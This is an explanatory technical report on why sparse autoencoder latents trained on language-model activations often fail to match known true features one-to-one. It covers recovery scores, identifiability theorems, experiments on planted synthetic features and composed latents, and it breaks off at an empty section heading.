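# Why learned sparse features often cannot be matched one-to-one with known true features

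## What does it mean to match a latent to a true feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into simpler parts called latents. An autoencoder may have thousands or millions of latents, and many respond to something a person can name. But it is hard to tell whether they are also the parts that make up the larger network's states. One way to measure this is to build artificial data from known components, train an autoencoder on it, and count how many of the components reappear among the latents. The count makes sense only if each component should have exactly one latent, which is often not the case.

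### Activations as sparse sums

For every word a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. This list, called the activation, is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The individual entries, called neurons, are poor units of meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

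The linear representation hypothesis offers a way out. It holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space and not to single neurons, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present. At the word "Canada", to take an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". In symbols, with $N$ features,

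$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature fires on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The sum is sparse, meaning that on any one input nearly all the $c_i$ are zero.

The formula allows $N$ to exceed the number of dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls it superposition when a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction from an overcomplete set (one with more directions than dimensions). These directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others.

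Sparsity makes it possible to recover more features than there are dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature fires, with strength $t$, then reading the activation along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers all three feature values exactly. But if all three features fire at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish that input from one on which no feature fired.

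The example assumes that the three directions are known. In a trained network they are unknown, and finding them from activations is harder than reading off strengths along known directions. Shi and colleagues grade the two claims separately, because strengths can be readable along the true directions even if the autoencoder hasn't found them. Matching latents to features concerns whether the autoencoder has found the directions.

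### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into $m$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$, one for each latent, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, w_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

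The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero; its simplest form is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The columns $w_j$ of the decoder matrix are the decoder directions. Together they form the dictionary, whose width is $m$. The formula for $\hat{x}$ has the same form as the sum of features above. Ideally, the $w_j$ will coincide with the $d_i$, and the $z_j$ with the $c_i$.

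Nothing in training enforces that directly. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. (Many versions add a further term that revives latents which have stopped firing.) An L1 autoencoder uses the sum of the $|z_j|$ as its penalty. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, and simply keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each input and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $b$ inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one while the average stays at $k$. That average number of active latents per input is the L0.

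The L1 penalty pulls every latent's strength toward zero. For example, if a single latent $z$ has to reproduce the number 2 under the loss $(z-2)^2 + z$, the loss is lowest at $z = 1.5$. TopK avoids this pull, but someone has to choose $k$ in advance, which amounts to guessing how many features fire at once.

In this report, "feature" always means a true component of the network, and "latent" means a component learned by the autoencoder. Early papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, used "feature" for both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two, as do Shi and colleagues, who point out that to show recovery, one has to establish whether a latent is a feature.

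### No answer key, and two substitutes

For a real language model, there is no list of true features to compare latents against. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity they could use to judge whether their autoencoder was working, as test loss is used for an ordinary network, but found nothing satisfactory. They also left open whether networks are composed of features in any deep sense or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a convenient description, a real network might have no unique set of true features, even in principle.

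Researchers therefore use substitutes, one of which is synthetic data built from known features. The experimenter picks a set of directions, randomly draws which of them fire on each sample and how strongly, adds them up, and trains an autoencoder on the sums alone. Because the experimenter knows every direction and every firing, they can compare the learned latents with the true features directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) validates proxy scores on such data because an autoencoder's ground-truth quality can be computed only there.

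A method that fails on planted data, where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, is unlikely to work on a real network, where the hypothesis may hold only roughly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore treat their benchmark as a lower bound. Success on planted data is weaker evidence, because it carries over to a real network only if the real features resemble the planted ones in number, frequency and correlation, and nobody knows these properties of real features.

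The other substitute keeps the real network and supplies labels. The researcher picks properties that a program can compute from the input, such as which piece stands on which square for a network that reads chess transcripts, and treats each property as if it were a feature. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with networks trained on chess and Othello moves. They used two measures. Coverage is how well single latents classify the board properties, and reconstruction is how well the board can be rebuilt from latents that fire with high precision. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries for chess scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction. Linear probes, classifiers fitted directly to the labels, scored 0.98 on both. Dictionaries trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11 on coverage and 0.01 on reconstruction.

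So the dictionaries picked up something that training had put into the network but missed a good part of what was there, and it is less clear what they missed. The probes show that the board can be read from the activations, but not that each square has its own direction. A coverage of 0.48 could mean that the latents are poor, or that the network's real components divide the board differently from the labels. High scores can also mislead. At layer 1, where probes find little board information, rebuilding the board scored 0.52 when pieces still on their starting squares counted, and 0.01 once the experimenters masked those squares.

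Labels can also be incomplete, so a latent that matches no label may be either noise or a real feature that nobody thought to list. Planted data avoids this problem because all its true features are known, which is why most work on one-to-one matching relies on it.

### Cosine similarity and the ambiguities that do no harm

To compare a latent with a planted feature, one usually compares directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

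$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose the planted features in a two-dimensional toy example are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and training produces two latents with decoder directions $w_1 = (0.96, 0.28)$ and $w_2 = (0.71, 0.71)$. The first latent has cosine 0.96 with $d_1$ and 0.28 with $d_2$, and most people would call it a slightly imperfect copy of $d_1$. The second has cosine 0.71 with both features, so it lies halfway between them and isn't a good copy of either.

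A cosine of 0.71 is unremarkable in two dimensions but high in many dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The typical cosine between two random directions shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension, and is about 0.06 in 256 dimensions. A cosine of 0.71 would then be strong evidence that the latent is related to the feature, though the latent would still not be a copy of it.

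Some differences between a learned dictionary and the planted one do not matter. Training does not put the latents in any particular order, so latent 17 may correspond to feature 402. The reconstruction does not fix the scale either, because doubling the length of $w_j$ and halving $z_j$ leaves their product unchanged. An L1 penalty on $z_j$ alone would favor shrinking $z_j$ and lengthening $w_j$, so every decoder direction is usually held at length one. If the codes may be negative, the sign is also arbitrary, because $(-z_j)(-w_j) = z_j w_j$. A ReLU fixes the sign by preventing the codes from going below zero.

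Cosine similarity does not depend on scale, a search over all pairs accounts for differences in order, and an absolute value accounts for differences in sign where needed. But no reordering, rescaling or change of sign turns the latent at $(0.71, 0.71)$ into $d_1$ or $d_2$. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ always fired together at equal strength, that latent alone would reconstruct every input perfectly, whereas the true features would need two active latents. It would therefore be the better solution by the measures used in training, even though it would be wrong when compared with the planted list.

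### The 2022 toy experiment

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, reports an early and influential test of whether sparse autoencoders recover planted features.

The synthetic data used 512 feature directions drawn at random in a 256-dimensional space. On average, 5 features fired in each sample, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The firings were somewhat correlated, and some features were more common than others, to make the data a little more like a real network's. For each sample, a draw from a correlated normal distribution was converted into one firing probability per feature. These probabilities were then shrunk exponentially down the list of features and rescaled to keep the average at 5 firings per sample. The autoencoder was a plain ReLU one with an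 L1 penalty, and in the main runs it also had 512 latents.

Their score was the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each planted feature $d_i$, take the highest cosine that any latent achieves, and average over the features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, \cos(w_j, d_i).$$

In the two-dimensional toy example above, $d_1$ gets 0.96 and $d_2$ gets 0.71, for a score of about 0.83. A dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score roughly 0.2. The score is a form of nearest matching because it pairs each feature with its nearest latent independently. Two features may therefore share a latent, and surplus latents don't lower the score. Conjecture's team themselves noted that the score would not reflect redundant copies of a feature.

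The autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the authors, who had thought it plausible that the latents would reconstruct the data well but have little to do with the features. The result held for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features, though recovery declined slowly toward the wide end. Wider dictionaries needed a stronger penalty. When the penalty was too weak, reconstruction was good but recovery was poor, so reconstruction error could not be used to measure recovery.

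In a real network the true features are unknown, so the score can't be computed against them. The team proposed comparing dictionaries with each other instead, reasoning that those that learn the true features should agree, while there are many ways to be wrong. The method is to train dictionaries of several widths and compute the MMCS between each one and the wider ones, with the narrower dictionary in the place of the planted features. If both have at least as many latents as there are true features, both should contain those features and agree closely on them. If the narrower one is too small, it will have learned blends of correlated features and should agree less. If both are too wide, each also has surplus latents that never fire and point in arbitrary directions, which lowers the average. Agreement should therefore peak when the narrower dictionary has exactly as many latents as there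 are features, and the team reported finding this peak on the toy data.

One weakness of this argument is that agreement between dictionaries could be high even at the wrong width. The report acknowledges that a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common features and miss the rare ones. Each of its latents would then almost perfectly match a latent in any larger dictionary. The method also assumes that a correct set of latents exists and that wider dictionaries contain the same set plus some unused latents.

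The signal was weak on a real language model with 31 million parameters. Agreement never rose above about 0.4, and no latents became inactive even in dictionaries of more than 100,000. The team suggested several possible causes, including autoencoders that were too small or undertrained and background noise in the data. A more fundamental explanation was that a real feature might be better described by a spread of directions than by a single one. Sharkey later commented that he strongly suspected undertraining. He also regretted publishing the tentative suggestion of over 100,000 features, which he felt many readers had taken too seriously.

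Sharkey also named two projects that used the same method or slight modifications of it, one by Huben and colleagues, which he supervised, and one by Bricken and colleagues. The toy result is still a fair demonstration that one-to-one recovery can happen, but its conditions were mild and later tests were harder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, where several common architectures explain about 70% of the variance but recover almost none of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and no architecture they tried recovers the features perfectly.

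### One latent per feature

A recovery count is based on the assumption that, given $N$ features and $m$ latents, each feature $i$ can be assigned its own latent $\pi(i)$. The latent's decoder direction $w_{\pi(i)}$ must equal $d_i$ up to scale, or have a cosine with it above an agreed threshold, and the latent must fire on exactly the inputs where the feature fires. Any leftover latents are assumed to be idle.

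When there are fewer latents than features ($m < N$), it is impossible to assign each feature its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training only 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features, because they expect dictionaries for real language models always to be narrower than the unknown number of features. Matching can also fail when there are enough latents. Several dictionaries that differ by more than order, scale and sign may fit the data equally well, and training may then find a different one from the one the experimenter planted. Latents may also represent combinations of features that occur together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this happens whenever the L0 is set below the true number of active features, even with as many latents as features.

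Widening the dictionary can also prevent a one-to-one match. A single latent may split into several more specific ones (feature splitting), or a general latent may stop firing on inputs where a more specific one has taken over its contribution (absorption). Several latents then each match only part of the feature. Some features may also not be directions. If a network places the days of the week around a circle, the circle takes up two dimensions, so there is no single $d_i$ for a latent to equal.

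## When does sparse data determine a unique dictionary?

A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, apart from harmless changes of order and scale. If it isn't identifiable, a low recovery score may reflect the data rather than the autoencoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions. The first is whether each activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. The second is whether only one dictionary could have produced the activations. The answer to the first can be yes even when the answer to the second is no.

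### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The feature directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are the columns of the dictionary matrix $D$, and a code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. If two different $k$-sparse codes $c$ and $c'$ give the same activation, then $D(c - c') = 0$. The difference $c - c'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ directions is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If the dictionary contains no such set, each activation has at most one $k$-sparse code.

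The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. The argument above shows that $k$-sparse codes are unique whenever

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

The directions $e_1 = (1,0)$, $e_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in the plane have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but $e_1 + e_2 - \sqrt{2}\, d_3 = 0$. With one active feature, $2k = 2$ is below the spark, so codes are unique and a nonzero point on one of the three lines can come from only one feature. With up to two active features, $2k = 4$ exceeds the spark, and codes are no longer unique. The point $(1,1)$ equals both $e_1 + e_2$ and $\sqrt{2}\, d_3$, so we cannot tell from the point alone whether the first two features were active or only the third.

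If strengths may be negative, the condition is both necessary and sufficient, because splitting any dependent set of $2k$ directions into two halves gives two codes for one point. If strengths cannot be negative, the condition may be stricter than necessary. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart also have spark 3, but every point of the plane lies on one of them or between exactly two, so its code with at most two active features is unique.

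In $n$ dimensions any $n + 1$ vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $n + 1$. Random directions reach that maximum with probability one. In 2022, Conjecture's team planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Their spark was therefore 257, so codes with up to 128 active features were unique. Only about 5 features were active at a time, so ambiguous codes were not an obstacle in that experiment.

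For a dictionary that isn't random, computing the spark is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, list two substitutes. One is the mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

Suppose a weighted sum of $2k$ directions equals zero, and look along the direction with the largest weight. The other $2k - 1$ directions have to cancel it, but each contributes at most $\mu$ times that weight. So if $\mu(2k-1) < 1$, no such sum exists and the spark exceeds $2k$. (Wang and colleagues print the weaker bound $\mu(k-1) < 1$. The plane example satisfies it for $k = 2$, since its coherence is 0.71, and yet $(1,1)$ has two codes.)

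Coherence is easy to compute but gives a conservative bound. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine a little under 0.3. The coherence bound then guarantees unique codes only up to $k = 2$, while the spark bound guarantees them up to $k = 128$.

The other substitute is the restricted isometry property, which requires that $D$ roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector. Uniqueness needs only half of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this half, the lower restricted isometry property: for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

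$$\lVert Dv \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } 2k\text{-sparse } v.$$

This is the spark condition with a margin $\gamma$, which matters when reconstruction is imperfect. If two $k$-sparse codes both reproduce an activation to within $\varepsilon$, their reconstructions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the codes differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. In the plane example, $\gamma$ is about 0.54 for one active feature and zero for two. The spark condition alone gives no such bound, because linearly independent directions can still nearly cancel.

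Random directions satisfy the restricted isometry property with high probability once the number of dimensions is a modest multiple of $k \log(N/k)$. For a million features ($N$) with 100 active at once ($k$), Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that about 920 dimensions are needed. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it assumes the formula's unknown constant is one, but it is well below the few thousand dimensions of a typical language model.

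A real dictionary may not behave like a random one. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but activate different latents on the same input. In planted data with random directions, however, the dictionary is harder to recover than the codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that an iterative solver recovers the codes well when given the true dictionary, but autoencoders learn dictionaries whose directions are substantially wrong.

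### Data that cannot separate the features

A dictionary can satisfy every condition above and still be impossible to recover, because those conditions concern only the features' directions, not how the features fire. This can happen, for example, when two features have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ but always fire together.

If two true features are always active together and their strengths vary freely, any two independent directions in the plane they span can reproduce the data with two active latents, as many as the true features need. Requiring non-negative strengths rules out some of these pairs, but incorrect ones can remain. With $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1)$, the data lie in the upper right quarter of the plane. The pair $(0.96, -0.28)$ and $(-0.28, 0.96)$ also reproduces every point there with non-negative strengths, because the wedge between them contains the whole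 quarter. An L1 penalty would favor the narrowest wedge that contains the data, which here is the true pair. TopK has no such penalty, so it does not favor the true pair over the other.

If $c_2$ is always $r$ times $c_1$, every activation is a multiple of $d_1 + r\, d_2$. As in the earlier toy example, one latent along this sum is enough to reconstruct every activation, and we can't tell from the data that the sum has two parts, let alone which two.

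A milder dependence also causes trouble. Suppose feature $j$ ("jazz", say) fires only when feature $i$ ("music") does, though music often fires without jazz. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$c_i\, d_i + c_j\, d_j = (c_i + \lambda c_j)\, d_i + c_j\, (d_j - \lambda d_i).$$

The right-hand side has the same number of active parts, they fire on exactly the same inputs as before, and no strength is negative, so the data cannot be used to choose between the two versions. But the direction for jazz has changed. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are perpendicular and $\lambda = 1$, the new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the planted one. That latent would be a poor match under a recovery score based on decoder directions but a perfect match under one based on firings.

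### The classical uniqueness results

Uniqueness theorems rule out such cases by requiring variety in how the features combine. Peng and colleagues credit Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), Hillar and Sommer (2015) and Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) with showing that, when the codes are rich enough, no other dictionary with the same number of directions and the same sparsity reproduces the data. Garfinkle and Hillar's result covers noisy signals. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite Hillar and Sommer and Gribonval and colleagues (2014) for the general requirement that the data be both sparse and diverse.

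A geometric argument, which Peng and colleagues write out for dictionaries of equal size, shows why variety is enough. Suppose at most $K$ features fire at once, and consider all inputs on which a particular set of $K$ features fires. If the strengths vary freely, the activations spread out over a $K$-dimensional subspace. An alternative dictionary with $K$ active latents can reach only finitely many subspaces, one for each choice of $K$ latents. Finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces can't cover a $K$-dimensional one, so one choice of $K$ latents must span all of it.

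Repeating this for every set of $K$ features pairs each set with a set of latents that spans the same subspace. If two sets of features share only feature $i$, their subspaces intersect in the line along $d_i$. The subspaces of the paired sets of latents must intersect in the same line, so those sets share exactly one latent, and it points along $d_i$. Every feature therefore has its own latent.

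The argument needs every combination of $K$ features to occur, with many inputs for each. A simple count gives a sufficient number. An alternative dictionary with $m$ latents has $\binom{m}{K}$ choices of $K$ latents. If more than $(K-1)\binom{m}{K}$ inputs use the same combination of features, and any $K of them are independent, then some choice of latents must account for $K$ independent inputs and hence for the whole subspace. With 512 features and exactly 5 active, there are about 290 billion combinations, so this requires more than $10^{23}$ inputs in total. Conjecture's autoencoder recovered its planted directions from a tiny fraction of that number, so the requirement is far from necessary.

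### Smaller and sparser alternatives

The classical results compare dictionaries of equal size and sparsity. Nobody knows how many features a network has or how many are active at once, so it would be useful to rule out dictionaries of other sizes and sparsities too. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind.

They define a dictionary as a set of unit directions and a rule that gives each input a non-negative code. Its size $m$ is the number of directions, and its description length $k$ is the largest number of directions that any one input uses. The directions must satisfy the lower restricted isometry property for $2k$-sparse vectors, which makes the codes unique. As a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis, they postulate that some dictionary of size $N$ and description length $K$ reproduces every activation of the network exactly.

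The variety assumption is $K$-richness. For each set of $K$ features, every input that uses only those features has a code listing their $K$ strengths. $K$-richness requires that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all these codes. For $K = 2$, this means that the pairs of strengths may not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. Features whose strengths always have the same ratio violate the condition. Features that always fire together also violate it, because no input then combines just one of them with a third feature.

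An alternative dictionary is efficient, in Peng and colleagues' sense, if any one of the following holds:

- it has the same size and description length as the true one ($m = N$ and $k = K$);
- it has a smaller description length ($k < K$), whatever its size;
- it has a smaller size and less than twice the description length ($m < N$ and $k < 2K$).

Theorem 1 states that if the true codes are $K$-rich, any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly is the true dictionary, except possibly for the order of its directions. Therefore, no exact dictionary uses fewer than $K$ active parts, and an exact dictionary with even one direction too few must use at least $2K$ active parts on some input. For example, if a network had 16,384 features with at most 25 active on any input, an exact dictionary of 16,383 directions would need at least 50 active parts on some input.

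The factor of two cannot be improved in general. In the plane example, let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $d_3$ fire one at a time, so that $K = 1$. Dropping $d_3$ leaves a smaller dictionary that still reproduces every input, but it needs two active directions whenever $d_3$ would have fired.

For typical directions the price is often much higher. Peng and colleagues also show that, for all but a negligible set of choices of $N$ directions in $n$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $m$ directions (more than $n$ of them) needs

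$$k \ge 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{N-m}{N}.$$

In 768 dimensions, a dictionary that is 10% too small would need at least 78 active parts, however few the true features need.

### The proof

The covering argument from the classical case shows that for each set of $K$ features, some set of $k$ alternative directions spans their whole subspace. Since the $K$ features are linearly independent, $k$ must be at least $K$. If $k = K$ and $m = N$, intersecting subspaces gives the true directions, as before.

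It remains to show that a smaller dictionary needs $k \ge 2K$. Suppose instead that $k \le 2K - 1$. Each feature direction $d_i$ is then a sum of at most $k$ alternative directions, in only one way. Link the feature to the directions in that sum. Small groups of features now obey two limits:

- A group of at most $2K$ features links to at least as many directions as it has members, because the members are independent and need that many dimensions.
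- A group of at most $K$ features links to at most $2K - 1$ directions, because one set of $k$ directions spans the entire group.

By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings, each feature can be paired with a different linked direction exactly when every group of features links to at least as many directions as it has members. The first limit guarantees this only for groups of up to $2K$ features. Peng and colleagues show that the two limits together guarantee it for all groups, which they believe is a new result about matchings.

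Suppose some group violates Hall's condition, and take the smallest such group. It has more than $2K$ members and links to exactly one direction fewer than it has members. If we set one member aside, we can assign each of the others a different direction. From these assignments we can build a tree that joins all the members, where each edge represents a different direction that both of its ends link to. Take a connected piece of the tree with $2K$ edges, and therefore $2K + 1$ features, and color the features so that every edge joins a red one to a blue one. One color has at most $K$ features. Every edge has an end of that color, so those features link to $2K$ different directions, which breaks the second limit. Hall's condition therefore holds for every group, so each feature can be assigned its own direction, and $m$ is at least $N$.

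Peng and colleagues say they proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They also supply proofs that a computer has checked in the formal language Lean.

### How far the assumptions hold

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different latents. If the postulate held, and training always found an exact and efficient dictionary, they would learn the same latents. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might take the strength of their conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. But the latents could equally differ because one of the other assumptions fails, or because training misses a unique answer.

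Exact reconstruction is the assumption that trained autoencoders most plainly violate. Their error on language models is never zero, and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for a dictionary that reconstructs the data with even a small error. A separate result from Peng and colleagues, the recovery principle, allows approximate reconstruction but covers only the more common features.

The number of active latents allowed also has to be about right. Suppose two perpendicular features fire one at a time, so that $K = 1$, and the autoencoder is allowed two active latents. The tilted pair from above, $(0.96, -0.28)$ and $(-0.28, 0.96)$, then reproduces every input exactly, even though its directions are wrong. Theorem 1 doesn't exclude this pair, because its description length is $2K$ and it is no smaller than the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't exclude dictionaries that are wider than the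 true one and use $K$ or more active parts, a natural case when someone trains a very wide autoencoder to be safe. $K$ is the maximum number of features that fire on any input, so if 5 fire on a typical input but 40 on the busiest one, $K$ is 40.

Real text does not contain every combination of features. For example, a passage about jazz is also about music, so the jazz feature never occurs without the music feature. Taken literally, $K$-richness is also impossible for any finite dataset when $K$ is 2 or more, since finitely many codes always lie on finitely many lines. Weaker assumptions may be enough. A theorem by Nelson and colleagues about pairs of autoencoders requires that, for each latent, two random inputs have a positive chance of sharing that latent and no other. A similar condition ensures that no two latents always occur together. The theorem also assumes that the strengths within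 each observed combination vary freely over some region. These conditions don't require every combination to occur, but they still exclude jazz and music, because any two inputs that share the jazz feature also share the music feature.

Finally, the postulate gives each feature a single direction and a single strength. A feature that spans a plane, such as weekdays arranged in a circle, acts like two directions that always fire together with varying strengths, and no basis for that plane is better than another. Peng and colleagues suggest that such curved structures can arise from one-dimensional features whose firings are correlated. If so, their theory could cover them.

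Shi and colleagues argue that applying a uniqueness theorem to real activations requires showing either that its assumptions hold or that its conclusion still holds when they don't. In their view, a latent with a recognizable meaning is not evidence of either. They also cite Cui and colleagues (2025), who calculated the best possible autoencoders for certain kinds of planted data and found that these autoencoders recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

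### Autoencoders designed for identifiability

In recent work, Nelson and colleagues try to bring a TopK autoencoder closer to meeting the conditions for uniqueness by making three changes. They let strengths be negative, because a TopK autoencoder often learns both a direction and its opposite, and such a pair has the highest possible coherence. They add a penalty that pushes the decoder directions toward restricted isometry. Checking every combination of latents would be infeasible, so the penalty covers only sets that are strongly active on the same input. They also replace the one-step encoder with one that refines its code five times.

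Their theorem guarantees that two autoencoders have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct well, satisfy this relaxed isometry condition and meet the variety assumptions above. The remaining difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Planted features do not appear in the theorem. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs, on the grounds that it can be measured on real networks and that runs that disagree cannot all be right.

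They tested the changes on 4,096 planted directions in 768 dimensions and on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Agreement between two runs here means the average absolute cosine between their decoder directions, matched one-to-one.

| Autoencoder | Error, planted | Agreement, planted | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| with negative strengths | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
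| and isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| and iterative encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On planted data the full method is almost perfectly repeatable. The first step accounts for most of the gain because the planted strengths were positive and negative equally often. An autoencoder with non-negative codes would have needed two latents for each feature, 8,192 in all, and it had 4,096. The isometry penalty made no difference on these data, but it raised agreement from 0.804 to 0.843 when the planted directions came in clusters.

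On Pythia, the full method had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement, below that of plain TopK. The same happened on a vision model. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing the iterative encoder. They may be right, but an error of 0.148 is far from the range where their theorem guarantees agreement, and nobody has shown that Pythia's activations meet the theorem's variety assumptions.

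Wang and colleagues fixed the order of the latents. Their ordered autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from only its first $\ell$ latents, with $\ell$ varying at random, so that the most useful latents come first. This extends the Matryoshka autoencoder, which uses a few preset values of $\ell$. They state a theorem that any perfectly trained ordered autoencoder recovers the true dictionary, in order of how often the features fire, provided the spark exceeds twice the number of active features. But the proof infers that the dictionary is unique from the spark condition alone. Two perpendicular features that always fire together can satisfy that condition but still be impossible to separate, so the theorem also needs an assumption about variety in the data.

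In Wang and colleagues' main toy experiment, with 100 planted features in 80 dimensions and 5 active at a time, the average cosine with the planted directions was 0.814 for the ordered autoencoder and 0.479 for a plain one. The planted dictionary was identifiable because random directions in 80 dimensions have spark 81 and every combination of five features could occur, so the plain autoencoder's low score was a failure of training. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the ordering, since Wang and colleagues also froze the latents one after another during training. In a second toy experiment, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, plain TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders matched the planted features about as well as the ordered one, scoring around 0.9 when all features were about equally common.

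On the language model Gemma-2-2B, ordered autoencoders from different runs put their latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka ones. Their early latents also agreed more closely, though their full dictionaries agreed less. But runs can agree on features that are partly wrong. In the first toy experiment, the plain autoencoders had an average cosine of 0.572 with one another but only 0.479 with the planted features.

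## Why do latents learn combinations of features?

The uniqueness theorems assume that features occur in many different combinations. If some features mostly occur together, one latent for the whole combination may lower the training loss more than a separate latent for each feature. A latent whose direction combines features in this way is called a composed latent.

### Two colors and two shapes

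Suppose every input shows either a square or a circle, colored either red or blue. Each of these four features has its own unit-length direction, perpendicular to the other three, and fires at strength 1 whenever it is present. Only four activations are then possible. The one for a red square is $d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}}$.

A dictionary of the four planted directions reconstructs all four activations exactly. So does a dictionary of four composed latents, one for each pair of color and shape, such as

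$$w_{\text{red square}} = \frac{d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the direction length one, so the latent has to fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$ to reproduce a red square.

| Dictionary | Width | Active latents per input | L1 cost per input | Highest cosine with a planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Composed | 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

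The composed dictionary is just as accurate and sparser, so an L1 autoencoder reaches a lower loss with it. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can reconstruct the data exactly only with composed latents. But each composed latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with one color and one shape, so a recovery count with a threshold of 0.9 would find none of the four features.

The example violates $K$-richness, the assumption that every set of $K$ features fires together at freely varying strengths. Here $K$ is 2, but red and blue never fire together, and red and square always fire at the same ratio. If the data were $K$-rich, Peng and colleagues' theorem would rule out the composed dictionary, because that dictionary uses fewer than $K$ latents per input.

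### Wider dictionaries and varying strengths

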